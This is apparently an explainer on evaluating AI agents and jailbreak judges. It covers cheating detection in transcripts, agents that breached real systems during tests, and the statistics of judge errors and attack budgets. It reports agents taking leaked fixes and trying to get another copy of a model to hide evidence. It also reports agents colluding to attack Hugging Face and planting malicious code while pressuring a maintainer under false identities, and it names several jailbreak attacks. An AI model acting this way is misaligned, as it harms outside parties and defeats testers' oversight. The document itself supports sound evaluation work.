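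A better approach, where possible, is to remove the shortcut and run the test again. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports a study of SWE-bench Pro by Cursor, which makes programming tools. In 63% of its successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked this, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks itself. If both figures describe the same set of runs, counting the retrieved fixes as failures would have given a score of about 32%. This is a second-hand account of a study by a company with a competing model, but it shows how far counting shortcuts as failures can understate an agent's ability.

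Cheating is also a finding in its own right, since an agent that ignores the rules of a test may ignore other rules. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But reviewers who catch obvious cheating might still miss subtler cheating. METR notes that the model sometimes tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, and says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

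### Finding cheating in transcripts

A success check examines only the final result, so finding a shortcut usually means reading through the steps the agent took. Reviewers first have to agree on what counts as cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that benchmarks differ on whether to count a failed attempt to cheat, or an attempt the agent abandoned before solving the task honestly. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of 3,810 passing runs, requires evidence that the agent used a specific way around the test, chose it knowingly (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and affected its grade or tried to. A pass that doesn't meet this standard can still be unearned. For example, an agent that stumbles on a leaked answer hasn't necessarily cheated, but its pass isn't evidence of skill.

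People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so CAISI built a reviewing tool from language models:

1. The testers describe the behaviour they are looking for, with examples of what counts and what doesn't.
2. The reviewing model reads the transcript. It also learns whether the agent passed and what the intended solution was.
3. The first version flags too much, for example every internet search. People check the flags and tighten the description.
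4. Several models review each transcript independently. Where they disagree, the testers look for an unclear rule.
5. People store their verdicts so that they can check later versions of the tool against them.

Without the intended solution, the reviewing models often mistook a legitimate solution to a hacking challenge for an unintended one. CAISI also found problems in its own instructions to agents. Some omitted the rule against looking up solutions, and a rule for CVE-Bench was so broad that it seemed to forbid inspecting the target's source code, a normal part of the task. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms.

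People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, so few of these should be false alarms. Missed cases are harder to count. Testers can estimate them by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag. They can also run the tool on tasks with built-in shortcuts that software can detect with certainty, like those in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). A tool that finds 45 of 50 known cases misses about 10% of that kind, though it may miss more of the kinds that nobody planted.

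The best results come from both fixing the benchmark and reviewing the agent's runs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to cheating to some degree. After the developer removed one source of leaked solutions, a model and human reviewers checked the runs and found no significant cheating.

### Tests that reached real systems

Agents sometimes find shortcuts outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's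 scorer worked. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* notes that the incident renewed scrutiny of AI testing.

The harm to Hugging Face is reason enough to prevent this behavior, which also ruined the measurement. Agents that share what they learn aren't independent, so 1,200 of their runs provide far less evidence than 1,200 independent runs would. An agent that gets help from outside the environment is no longer doing the task the testers set. Testers therefore have to isolate runs from one another and from the internet, and keep the scorer out of the agents' reach.

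Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A configuration file describes the boundary the testers intended, which may differ from the actual one. So before each run, testers can check from inside the environment that outside systems are unreachable.

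The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on during an evaluation described in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. Seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute has found no evidence of resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that no agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed part of the institute's system.

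The figures don't support a general rate. Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and materials left by earlier ones. The developers' safety filters were also off, so that the institute could measure the models' full abilities.

An ordinary flaw in task validity was part of the cause. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends using an automatic solver to show that a task is possible as set. A solvable task might not have prevented the behaviour, though, because some agents behaved the same way even with the instructions they needed. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI now plans to check that tasks can be solved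 by the intended route, to require a reason for any internet access, and to monitor runs as they happen.

OpenAI built a test from its own incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. These are the developer's own figures, and a model may behave better if it recognises the test. The approach is still useful because testers who suspect that impossible tasks provoke this behaviour can study it deliberately in a closed environment.

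### Realism and isolation

The UK institute had good reason to leave internet access on, since a human attacker would have it and an agent that can't download tools or read documentation may look less capable than it is. When a skill is dangerous, underestimating it is the more serious error. An agent may also recognize that it is being tested if the environment is obviously artificial.

But open access can also make a test less valid. It lets agents look up answers, as CAISI and Cursor found, and it makes results depend on when the test is run, as OSWorld's broken tasks showed. It also puts people who never agreed to take part at risk. The argument for full access is also weaker because much of the realism that testers want comes from a few specific resources.

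CAISI now sets internet access by type of test. Its coding evaluations run offline, while its cybersecurity evaluations allow agents to install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. These permissions cover most of the legitimate internet uses that CAISI had seen in its transcripts. Even an approved site may contain an answer or let an agent post something, so testers still have to monitor the traffic. Testers can measure how the restrictions affect scores by running some low-risk tasks with and without them. If an agent solves 70% of the tasks offline and 74% with the approved sites, isolation has lowered its score only slightly. A gap of 30 points would suggest that the offline score seriously understates the agent's ability, or that the agent found answers on the approved sites, and the transcripts should show which.

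Some behaviour can't be tested under any of these compromises. For example, testers can't let an agent deceive strangers to measure how well it does so. They can simulate the strangers or recruit people who consent, but either may respond differently from someone who suspects nothing.

B is easier for the company to test, because its work involves files and email instead of hacking. The company could reproduce most of B's job with invented customers, a copy of its real folder structure and a mail server that accepts messages without delivering them. If B sends a customer's records to a stranger, the success check will find the message on that server, and no real customer will be harmed.

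## How automated judges decide success, and how often they are wrong

A simple program can find a forbidden email, but it can't tell whether a chat response would help someone commit fraud. That judgment requires reading the response, and in an automated pipeline another model usually does this. The company's judge flagged 30 of A's 200 responses and 18 of B's, but nobody has checked whether those verdicts are right.

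### What different judges read and return

| Judge | What it gets | What it returns | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | The response | Success if the response contains no refusal phrase | Counting useless text as help |
| Trained classifier | The test goal and the response | Yes or no | Misreading responses unlike its training examples |
| Model with a rubric | The goal, the response and written criteria | Yes or no, or a score that testers compare with a threshold | Applying its own idea of harm |
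| Panel of judges | The same as its members | A vote or an average | Repeating an error that its members share |
| Person | The goal, the response and the policy | A label, often on a scale | Disagreeing with other people on borderline cases |

Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run, but they can count useless text as help, as one did with HarmBench's harmless paragraphs. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge with the majority vote of three experts. The keyword rule matched the experts' majority vote on 62% of responses, and GPT-4 matched it on 92%. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, so the difference in agreement came entirely from false positives. The keyword rule counted 53.2% of the real failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

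Some researchers use content-moderation classifiers instead, but these detect toxic language, so they may flag a rude refusal and miss calm instructions for fraud. The HarmBench classifier suits red teaming better because its developers trained it to decide whether a response carries out a specific behaviour.

StrongREJECT is a rubric for catching responses that seem to comply but contain little useful information. A model gives refusals a score of zero and rates how specific and how convincing every other response is. The software then combines the two ratings into a score from 0 to 1. A smaller model trained to produce the score directly is also available. JADES, a newer judge, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences that answer each one, and adds up the scores for those answers.

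*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same two sets of human labels. On 400 responses that included refusals, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. On 330 harder responses, none of them an outright refusal, JADES agreed 95.2% of the time, StrongREJECT 93.0%, and JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, 85.5%. A judge that always answered "no" would have scored 78% on this second set, because only 73 of the 330 attacks had succeeded. JailbreakBench's published precision and F1 score imply that it flagged 85 responses as successful attacks and was wrong about 30 of them.

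Mu concludes that breaking the decision into parts helps. The evidence for this is fairly good, because all the judges that need a general-purpose model used the same one. JADES's developers created the first set of labels, which may have favoured it, but it also came first on the second set, which a competitor's developers created. Both sets are in English, and the first contains responses from models as old as GPT-3.5.

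A detailed rubric is useful only if the judge follows it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as safety judges and found that they mostly applied their default standard of what is unsafe, even when the prompt gave them a different policy. The company's success criterion excludes help that a basic web search would provide, but a judge might flag such help anyway. The testers can check this by having the judge score the same borderline responses with and without that exclusion in its instructions. If no verdict changes, the judge is probably ignoring the exclusion.

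Asking for finer scores may not help either. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), a model marked students' answers to science questions. It matched the reference marks 76% of the time with two possible labels but only 57% with five. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The study tested marking schoolwork rather than red teaming, but its result is a reason not to read much into small differences between a judge's scores.

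### How judge errors change a success rate

The judge's flags come from two sources. Some are real successes that it recognises, which make up a share $\mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha$ of all responses, where $\alpha$ is the true success rate. The others are real failures that it mistakes for successes, a share $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$. For single attempts, the expected ASR is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

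The keyword rule would have given an ASR of 66% in that study, although its agreement and error rates imply that about 38% of the attacks succeeded. The rule caught 86.8% of the successful attacks (33% of all responses) but also wrongly flagged 53.2% of the failed ones (another 33%), so half of the successes it counted were false. The GPT-4 judge would have given an ASR of about 36%.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, because there are more failed attacks that the judge can mistake for successes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge overstates the true success rate when that rate is below $\mathrm{FPR}/(\mathrm{FPR}+1-\mathrm{TPR})$ and understates it above that. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the threshold is one third. Well-defended systems are usually far below it, so even this fairly good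 judge makes them look less safe than they are.

Solving the equation for $\alpha$ gives the correction:

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the company's judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 on both assistants, then

$$\alpha_A=\frac{0.15-0.05}{0.85}\approx 11.8\%\qquad \alpha_B=\frac{0.09-0.05}{0.85}\approx 4.7\%$$

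Both assistants' true attack success rates are lower than their measured ASRs, and the gap between the assistants is slightly wider, at 7.1 percentage points instead of 6. A judge with the same error rates on both systems shrinks the true gap by a factor of $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, here 0.85. More than half of B's 18 flags are probably false, because the judge catches only about 8.5 of the roughly 9.4 attacks that really succeeded against B.

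The correction makes the estimate less precise, since the testers also have to estimate the judge's error rates. If they measured the TPR on 100 labelled successes and the FPR on 100 labelled failures, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 4% to 19% for A. The interval widens as the TPR gets closer to the FPR, and a judge whose TPR equals its FPR provides no information. The corrected rate can also be negative. With an FPR of 0.10, B's 9% would become about −1%, either because the error rates don't fit B's responses or because chance has produced fewer flags than expected.

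### When the judge makes different errors on each system

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe systems, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%. The judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each system, but the expected measured ASR is 60% for one and 46% for the other.

This happens because 80% accuracy can come from different mixtures of errors. The figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, where it flags too much, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, where it misses more. Someone who checked only the judge's accuracy would have found it equally good on both systems and trusted a 14-point difference that didn't exist.

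This could easily happen to the company. Perhaps A tends to explain at length how a type of fraud works before declining to help, and the judge often mistakes the explanation for assistance. If the FPR is 0.10 on A's responses and still 0.05 on B's, A's true rate is

$$\alpha_A=\frac{0.15-0.10}{0.80}\approx 6.3\%$$

B's rate stays at 4.7%, so the gap falls from 7.1 points to 1.6. The company's claim that B is safer therefore depends on whether the judge misreads 5% or 10% of A's failures. A small check can't show which, because with 100 labelled failures from each assistant, the testers would expect the judge to make about five mistakes on one set and ten on the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

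Chouldechova and colleagues collected several cases from earlier studies in which judges' errors varied with the target model or attack method. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Judges may also favour text from their own model. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt can make the target produce confused text, which some judges count as success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and attack method, which few studies do.

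The problem also affects comparisons of one system with and without an attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 prompts to eight open models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They also found that model judges tended to flag safe responses as unsafe. If these errors were equally common in both conditions, they inflated both rates but can't have caused the 7.57-point rise. But if attacks make responses stranger and harder to judge, some of the rise may be due to judge errors. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, and Maple and colleagues list the judges' behaviour among the possible reasons.

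### A study of 6,642 flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), the largest of these checks on judges, argues that judges usually pass their validation tests because the responses in those tests are too ordinary. Red teaming produces unfamiliar responses because attacks distort the text, each target model has its own style, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others.

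The researchers chose 100 of HarmBench's harmful requests at random and used them against Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen3 32B. They compared five attacks:

| Attack | How it works | Use of a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the request unchanged, several times | Only for scoring |
| GCG | Searches for a string of characters that makes the target agree | Only for scoring |
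| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the request | Only for scoring, in the study's classification |
| Best-of-N | Makes random changes to the characters, up to 10,000 times | Picks the response most likely to be harmful |
| GCG-REINFORCE | A version of GCG | The judge's scores guide the search |

The trained version of StrongREJECT scored every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these and paid annotators to label the other 4,272. Labellers rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. They judged whether the model was complying, regardless of whether its instructions would work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a response was harmful.

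The paper lists the labels as 1,437 harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The counts appear right. According to the paper, the number of responses falls steadily from score 1 to score 5, so the two harmless scores (1 and 2) are the most common and must cover at least 40% of the responses. That rules out a harmless share of 22%. People therefore judged that nearly four in five of the responses StrongREJECT had flagged were harmless.

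The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the responses. Each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of variation | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Attack and model together | The HarmBench classifier was right on as few as 45% of Llama's responses to direct prompting, but up to 58% of those from the larger Gemma |
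| Model | Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge |
| Kind of harm | Accuracy varied considerably between individual requests and between categories |
| Decision threshold | Changing JailJudge's threshold didn't help. On Llama's responses its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack |

One correction for false positives multiplies each attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. Best-of-N makes thousands of attempts per request, and each one can trigger a false positive.

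They also found that responses didn't become more harmful as the attack searches went on. This is weaker evidence, because the labelled set left out everything StrongREJECT had rejected. Many early failures will therefore be missing, which the researchers acknowledge probably explains why harmfulness was already high at the start.

### Why the judges did so badly

According to the study's summary, judges perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial evaluations. This result describes the responses that people labelled, all of which had already misled or convinced one judge, so the obvious refusals had been removed. If a judge correctly dismisses 900 plain refusals and is right about 55 of 100 difficult responses, its accuracy is 95.5% on the whole set and 55% on the difficult responses. Both figures are correct, but neither is the judge's general accuracy.

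Leaving out refusals can't fully explain the disagreement, because StrongREJECT agreed with people on 93.0% of Mu's second set, which had no refusals either. But Mu used the rubric version of StrongREJECT with a newer model, and the responses all came from GPT-4o mini, which is probably more coherent than a model with one billion parameters. More importantly, Mu's responses had not been chosen for being flagged by a judge. Selecting responses that one judge flagged concentrates that judge's mistakes, and other judges are likely to make many of the same ones. Part of the disagreement may also be about definitions, since Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3 are moderation tools that look for unsafe content, not specifically for compliance.

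The finding still matters despite this selection, because an ASR counts the responses that the judge flags. If most of those flags are false, the published rate is badly inflated, no matter how many refusals the judge correctly dismissed. The 22% is an average over whichever attacks and models produced the most flags, so it shouldn't be applied to other studies.

Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT rejected, so the number of real successes it missed is unknown. Its TPR and FPR are therefore also unknown, which makes the full correction impossible. Multiplying the ASR by precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the missed successes, so the corrected rates are likely to be somewhat too low.

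### Correcting the rate with human labels

Precision correction requires people to read only the flagged responses, but a precision measured on one system may be wrong for another because it depends on how often attacks succeed as well as on the judge. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 on both assistants, about 71% of the attacks flagged as successful on A really succeeded, compared with only 47% on B. Applying A's precision to B would put B's attack success rate at 6.4% instead of 4.7%.

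The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this problem because it uses the judge's true and false positive rates. Lee and colleagues prefer it because people often label a set of responses once and reuse it for later tests with different success rates. But the correction requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and the previous examples show that they may not.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can fail badly. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge how accurately two small models answered biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second.

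| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates shared between models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse without indicating that it was uncertain. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but tripled its size. The judge was exceptionally poor on the first model, where its true positive rate was only nine points above its false positive rate, compared with 82 points for the GPT-4 judge in the keyword comparison. The case also involves knowledge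 questions, so it shows the risk of shared calibration but does not estimate how wrong red-teaming studies are.

Prediction-powered inference starts from a random sample of the target's responses that people have labelled, and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise. In the version that Fiedler tested, the estimate is

$$\hat{\alpha}=h+\lambda\,(j_{\mathrm{rest}}-j_{\mathrm{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the success rate that people found in the sample, $j_{\mathrm{sample}}$ is the judge's rate on the same responses, and $j_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is its rate on the unlabelled responses. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is, and a weight of zero ignores the judge. For example, people might label 50 of B's 200 responses and find three successes (6%), while the judge flags five of the 50 (10%) and 13 of the other 150 (8.7%). With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is $6\%+(8.7\%-10\%)\approx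 4.7\%$. The judge's systematic errors largely cancel because they affect both of its rates.

This seems the best default when testers can get a random sample from every target, as Fiedler recommends. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels come from a set with a different success rate and there is good evidence that the judge's error rates haven't changed. Fiedler suggests reporting $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ for each model, with its uncertainty, and weakening the claim if the values differ between models. Even similar values don't guarantee a sound comparison. In his mathematics example, the diagnostics looked acceptable, but the shared correction produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

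### Panels and separate judges

Adding judges costs less than adding people, but it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they often made the same ones. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected them. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but each was right on only 17% to 30% of the responses that all the other judges had misjudged.

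Disagreement can still be a good way to choose which answers a person should check. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and sent the answer to a person when too few of the grades agreed. Requiring more agreement raised accuracy on the remaining two-label grades from 77.4% to 81.1%, but reduced the share of answers graded automatically from 98.2% to 85.6%. Nearly a fifth of these grades were still wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake across runs.

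HarmBench keeps its final judge out of the search for attacks, but this offers little protection if the judge used in the search makes the same errors. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an experiment that picked the best of many responses, this time using a separate scorer for the selection instead of the final judge. The ASR was only modestly lower. The selection may have exploited few of the final judge's errors, or the separate scorer may have shared those errors, since it had the same kind of training. Only human labels could distinguish these explanations. Attackers may also try to manipulate a judge, as *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes, so testers should treat the responses being judged as untrusted input.

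The coin-flip study proposes three other remedies, one of which is to collect several flagged responses per request before counting it as a success. If 22% of flags are real and the errors are independent, five flags give about a 70% chance of at least one real success. But errors on the same request probably aren't independent, and reading the five responses would show whether any of them is a real success.

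ReliableBench is a set of the 41 requests that judges handled most consistently. Judges' average accuracy was 70% on these requests, compared with 57% on all 100 (a figure caption gives 53%). The researchers selected the requests using the same labels on which they measured this improvement, so it may be smaller on new responses. Dropping the harms that are hard to judge also changes what the test measures, and those harms may be the ones that matter most. The researchers' other dataset, JudgeStressTest, doesn't have this drawback. It contains 971 responses on which at most one judge was right, and developers can use it to check whether a new judge makes the same mistakes as earlier ones.

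### How the company could check its own judge

The company doesn't need a correction formula for 400 responses, because one person could label them all in about 13 hours at two minutes each. An automated judge becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of responses or the test has to run every week.

Even then, human labels alone may give a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when correction is more precise, assuming that the judge can score an unlimited number of responses. The safer the system, the more accurate the judge must be to meet this condition. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 meets it at A's true rate of 11.8% but not at B's 4.7%.

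For a larger test, the testers could have people read every flagged response from each assistant and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The readers shouldn't know which assistant wrote a response or what the judge decided. With A's present numbers, for example, they might confirm 21 of the 30 flags and find one missed success among 50 of the 170 unflagged responses. Scaling that one miss up to all 170 gives 3.4, so the estimated true rate is $(21+3.4)/200\approx 12\%$.

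The 21 successes are confirmed, but the estimate of 3.4 missed successes is very uncertain. One success in a sample of 50 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 18 among the 170 unflagged responses, so A's true rate could be close to 20%. Labelling more of the unflagged responses is tedious, because nearly all of them will be refusals, but it is the only way to find out how many successes the judge misses.

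## Counting successes: attempt budgets and statistical uncertainty

Even if people had confirmed every verdict on A and B, the 15% and the 9% would be hard to interpret. Each assistant received each request only once, but a customer who gets a refusal can send the same request again, and a program can send it a thousand times. With only 200 goals, the gap between the assistants could also be due to chance.

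### One name for several rates

When testers try several attacks, the attack success rate depends on how they combine the results. Suppose they have three prompt templates, each of which puts different wording around a request, and try each template once on each of the same 200 goals. The templates succeed on 20, 25 and 30 goals, and no two templates succeed on the same goal.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
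|---|---|---|
| Average one-attempt rate | 75 successes out of 600 attempts | 12.5% |
| Best single template | 30 goals out of 200 | 15% |
| Any of the three templates | 75 goals out of 200 | 37.5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish six such quantities in the jailbreaking literature. Some papers use "Top-1" for success with the best single template, while others use it for success with any template. The best template's 15% is also probably a little too high. If three templates are about equally good, one will come out ahead by luck, and its rate is likely to fall on new goals.

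### How success grows with the number of attempts

If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in }K\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K$$

For a set of $n$ goals, the any-of-K rate is the average of this expression over the goals:

$$\text{any-of-}K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

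It depends on how $p$ varies between goals, which the one-attempt rate doesn't show. The table gives four sets of goals that all have a one-attempt rate of 9%. The middle rows use beta distributions, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1.

| How the goals differ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has $p=0.09$ | 9% | 61% | Nearly 100% |
| Moderately (beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 9.1) | 9% | 49% | 89% |
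| Widely (beta distribution with parameters 0.09 and 0.91) | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| A tenth of the goals have $p=0.9$ and the rest have $p=0$ | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The assistant in the first row refuses most of the time but will eventually comply with any request, while the one in the last row has a few severe gaps and is otherwise secure. They need different fixes, but a test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish them. Putting the average of 9% into the formula for a single goal gives 61%. This is the highest any-of-10 rate possible with that average, because any variation in success rates between goals lowers it.

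To find out which case they have, testers need several responses to each goal. If they collect $N$ responses to a goal and $c$ of them are successes, they can estimate the any-of-K rate for that goal as

$$1-\binom{N-c}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $K$ responses that contain at least one success. With two successes in 20 responses, the any-of-10 estimate is 76%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into $1-(1-p)^K$ would give 65%, and this shortcut is too low on average.

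Predicting success over 10,000 attempts from a few dozen requires an assumption about how $p$ varies across goals. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments on mathematics problems and jailbreaks in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. For a single goal, it falls much faster, at an exponential rate. One would expect the slower decline if some goals are far harder than others. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) find that the standard ways of fitting such curves have statistical faults that make predictions less accurate, especially with little data. They get more accurate predictions from a beta-binomial model, which assumes that $p$ follows a beta distribution.

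*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) applies the beta-binomial model to jailbreaking and treats every attempt as an independent run of the attacker, target and judge together. The model's $p$ is the chance that the judge reports a success, so it includes the judge's mistakes. The independence assumption also fits poorly when the attacker learns from each refusal. In that case, testers have to measure the success rate at the number of attempts they care about, or at least be wary of extrapolating.

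### Comparisons with unequal attempts

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack on Llama 2 13B and 0.31 for GCG. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target generates text. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the paper's description how each figure was produced. Huang's team collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG searched for 500 steps, but the target then produced only one response per goal.

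The 0.89 is thus roughly the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single attempt. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. GCG could still be the weaker attack, but these figures don't show it. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

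They also tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. For 100 harmful requests, they collected 49 responses with each of the 49 settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes had little effect on the average, but even a small chance per attempt makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely.

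Another experiment used the 160 prompts from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues. That study had given 17 jailbreaking methods about 50 attempts per goal but had tried each unchanged prompt only once. The unchanged prompts succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each one 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%. In the original study, the best jailbreaking method had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

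This result is a good reason to doubt that the elaborate methods beat plain repetition. It is much weaker evidence that Llama 2 gave harmful help on 83% of the goals. Many of the prompts were harmless or borderline, the judge was different from the one Chu's team used, and text sampled at such a high temperature can be incoherent, which gives a judge many chances to make mistakes.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. They used 50 requests to test two attacks on Vicuna 7B, an old open model. One attack, DeepInception, puts the request into a fictional scenario, and the other, rewriting, has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly.

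| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one response) | 64% (up to 25 responses) |
| Revised | 66% (five responses) | 16% (up to five responses) |

The revision also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues ran each setup only once and don't claim statistical significance. They recommend reporting success at several attempt budgets and sending the unchanged request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. That second comparison would have exposed the problem in Chu's study. Attacks given the same number of responses can still use different amounts of compute, since some also need many calls to other models.

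### Judge errors over many attempts

An any-of-K rate gives the judge $K$ chances to make a false positive. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in ten failed attempts is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 40\%$$

If B refused all 200 requests ten times each, the company's judge would therefore mark about 80 goals as achieved on average. With 50 attempts each, it would mark 92%, more than the 83% for Llama 2.

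Errors on the same goal are probably not independent. If the judge misread every response to the same 5% of goals and no others, repetition would leave the false rate at 5%. The true rate should lie between 5% and 40%, but testers can't tell where by checking individual responses. Nguyen and colleagues argue that testers should validate the whole procedure, including how it picks and combines responses.

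Their own experiment shows how widely judges' success rates can differ. They sent each of 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With a single response per request, all three judges reported no successes. With 100 responses, a keyword rule counted 100% of the goals as achieved, a trained classifier 80%, and a model with StrongREJECT's rubric 50%. A person who read the responses informally estimated about 42%. Some responses that the keyword rule counted as successes were incoherent.

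The rise from zero to roughly 40% or 50% probably reflects some real failures, though nobody validated the rubric judge and the person had no written criteria.

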